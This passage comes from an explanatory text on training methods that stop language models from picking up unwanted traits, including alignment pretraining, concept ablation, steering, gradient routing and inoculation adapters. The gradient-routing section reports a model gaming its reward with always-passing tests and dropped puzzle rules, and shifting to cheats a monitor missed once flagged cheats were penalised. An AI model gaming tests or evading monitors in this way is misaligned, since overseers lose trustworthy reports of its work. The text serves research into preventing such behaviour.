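*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that removing the bad examples instead throws away useful material when wanted and unwanted traits occur in the same examples, as Spanish and capitals did. It proposes inoculating only some of the examples and reports that this narrows the range of prompts that bring the unwanted trait back.

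### How pretraining text portrays AI

Part of the prior that a model acquires in pretraining concerns AI itself. Much writing about AI describes systems that deceive or harm people, and a model that learns to behave as an AI assistant may draw on those descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that portrayed AI in different ways.

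Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

This is strong evidence that data can shift the starting point from which a model interprets its later training. Unlike inoculation, the method does not require anyone to predict which flawed examples will turn up in fine-tuning, but only those who pretrain a model can use it.

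### Removing directions from the activations

Other methods leave the examples alone and restrict what the network can learn from them. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to an unwanted concept. A direction is a particular pattern across the many numbers that represent a word at some layer. If *v* is such a direction, with length 1, the method replaces each activation *h* during fine-tuning with

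*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

For example, removing the direction (0, 1) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). The gradient passed back through this step also has no component along the removed direction *v*, so the network cannot lower its loss by strengthening the concept that *v* represents and has to fit the examples in some other way.

The method works like an architectural constraint, but only during training. Like the fixed filters that kept telltale pixels from reaching the later layers of an image network, it leaves the shortcut in the data but makes it hard for the network to use.

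Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. Each model needed its own sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. People then had to identify which features represented the unwanted concept, so the method does not remove a concept that nobody recognises. A filter that blocks fine detail requires much less knowledge, because it works without anyone knowing what the telltale pixel will look like.

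Preventative steering adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. Because the model already shows the trait while the direction is present, training pushes it less toward learning the trait. The method is close to inoculation prompting, but it changes the activations instead of adding a sentence to the data. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compared the changes that training pushes toward under the two methods and found them partly similar. The similarity was greatest when the steering was close to zero and faded as it grew stronger, so it is weak evidence that the methods work in the same way.

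### Confining what is learned to one part of the network

Gradient routing controls which parts of a network each training example can change. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of that weight's next change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these gradients by numbers that depend on the example. Multiplying by zero stops an example from changing a given part of the network, so researchers can direct what the network learns from unwanted material into one part and delete that part afterwards.

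Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used this against reward hacking, which is earning reward by a route the designer did not intend. They added two sets of new units to every layer of a language model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor, which is a program that looks for cheating, then determined how strongly each attempt changed each set:

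| | Units to keep | Units to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the attempt | 0 | 2 |
| Monitor does not flag it | 1 | 1 |

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target sum. It wrote a solution and a program to test it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by writing a test that always passes, by dropping the rule that each number can be used only once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first.

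Penalizing the flagged attempts stopped the model from writing empty tests, but it then cheated on about 26% of attempts by dropping the rule. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. With gradient routing, the model still wrote empty tests on up to 38% of attempts while both sets of units were in place. After the researchers deleted one set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

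The other kinds of cheating probably failed to develop because the penalty was missing. An empty test kept earning the full reward, so training did not push the model to find cheats that the monitor would miss. Ward and colleagues also ran a version with the same two sets of units but no routing, and deleted one set at the end. That model still cheated about 22% of the time, so deleting spare units was not enough without the routing.

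Like convolution, gradient routing builds part of the outcome into the network's structure before training starts. Unlike convolution, which needs no labels, it needs a monitor that detects at least some of the unwanted behaviour. The full method also trained the units meant to be kept, without the others, on a separate set of programming problems where cheating was impossible. A designer may not always have such a set.

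### Comparisons on the same task

Ward and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting and preventative steering on the number puzzles. Both reduced cheating without eliminating it, and their models solved fewer puzzles than the one trained with gradient routing. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as routing. The advantage of gradient routing, a structural method, over inoculation prompting, a data method, therefore depended on the training problems, even with the same model.

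*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison, covering nine tasks and five model families. Each task combines a trait the model should learn with one it should not. In one, the model trains on dangerous sports advice in French and should pick up only the French. The researchers' own method first trains a small LoRA addition, called an adapter, to show the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, keep it fixed while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first.

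On average, these adapters gave the best trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, followed by inoculation prompting and preventative steering, then concept ablation fine-tuning. The uncertainty is large and the order changed from task to task, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular case. A fixed adapter with random weights did not help, which suggests that the benefit comes from the trait the adapter carries.

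The methods differed most clearly when the model could not show the unwanted trait on request. One task used a cipher the model did not know, another used hate speech that it refused to write, and a third used a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting did badly on these tasks, as the explanation of how it works predicts. Concept ablation did slightly better, preventative steering worked on two of the three, and the adapters worked on all three. With the simplest kind of adapter, none of the new prompts the researchers tried brought the unwanted trait back, while many did after inoculation prompting.

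Each team found that its own method performed best, but neither tested the other's (Riché and colleagues left out gradient routing, and Ward and colleagues left out concept ablation), so it is unclear how the two main structural methods compare.
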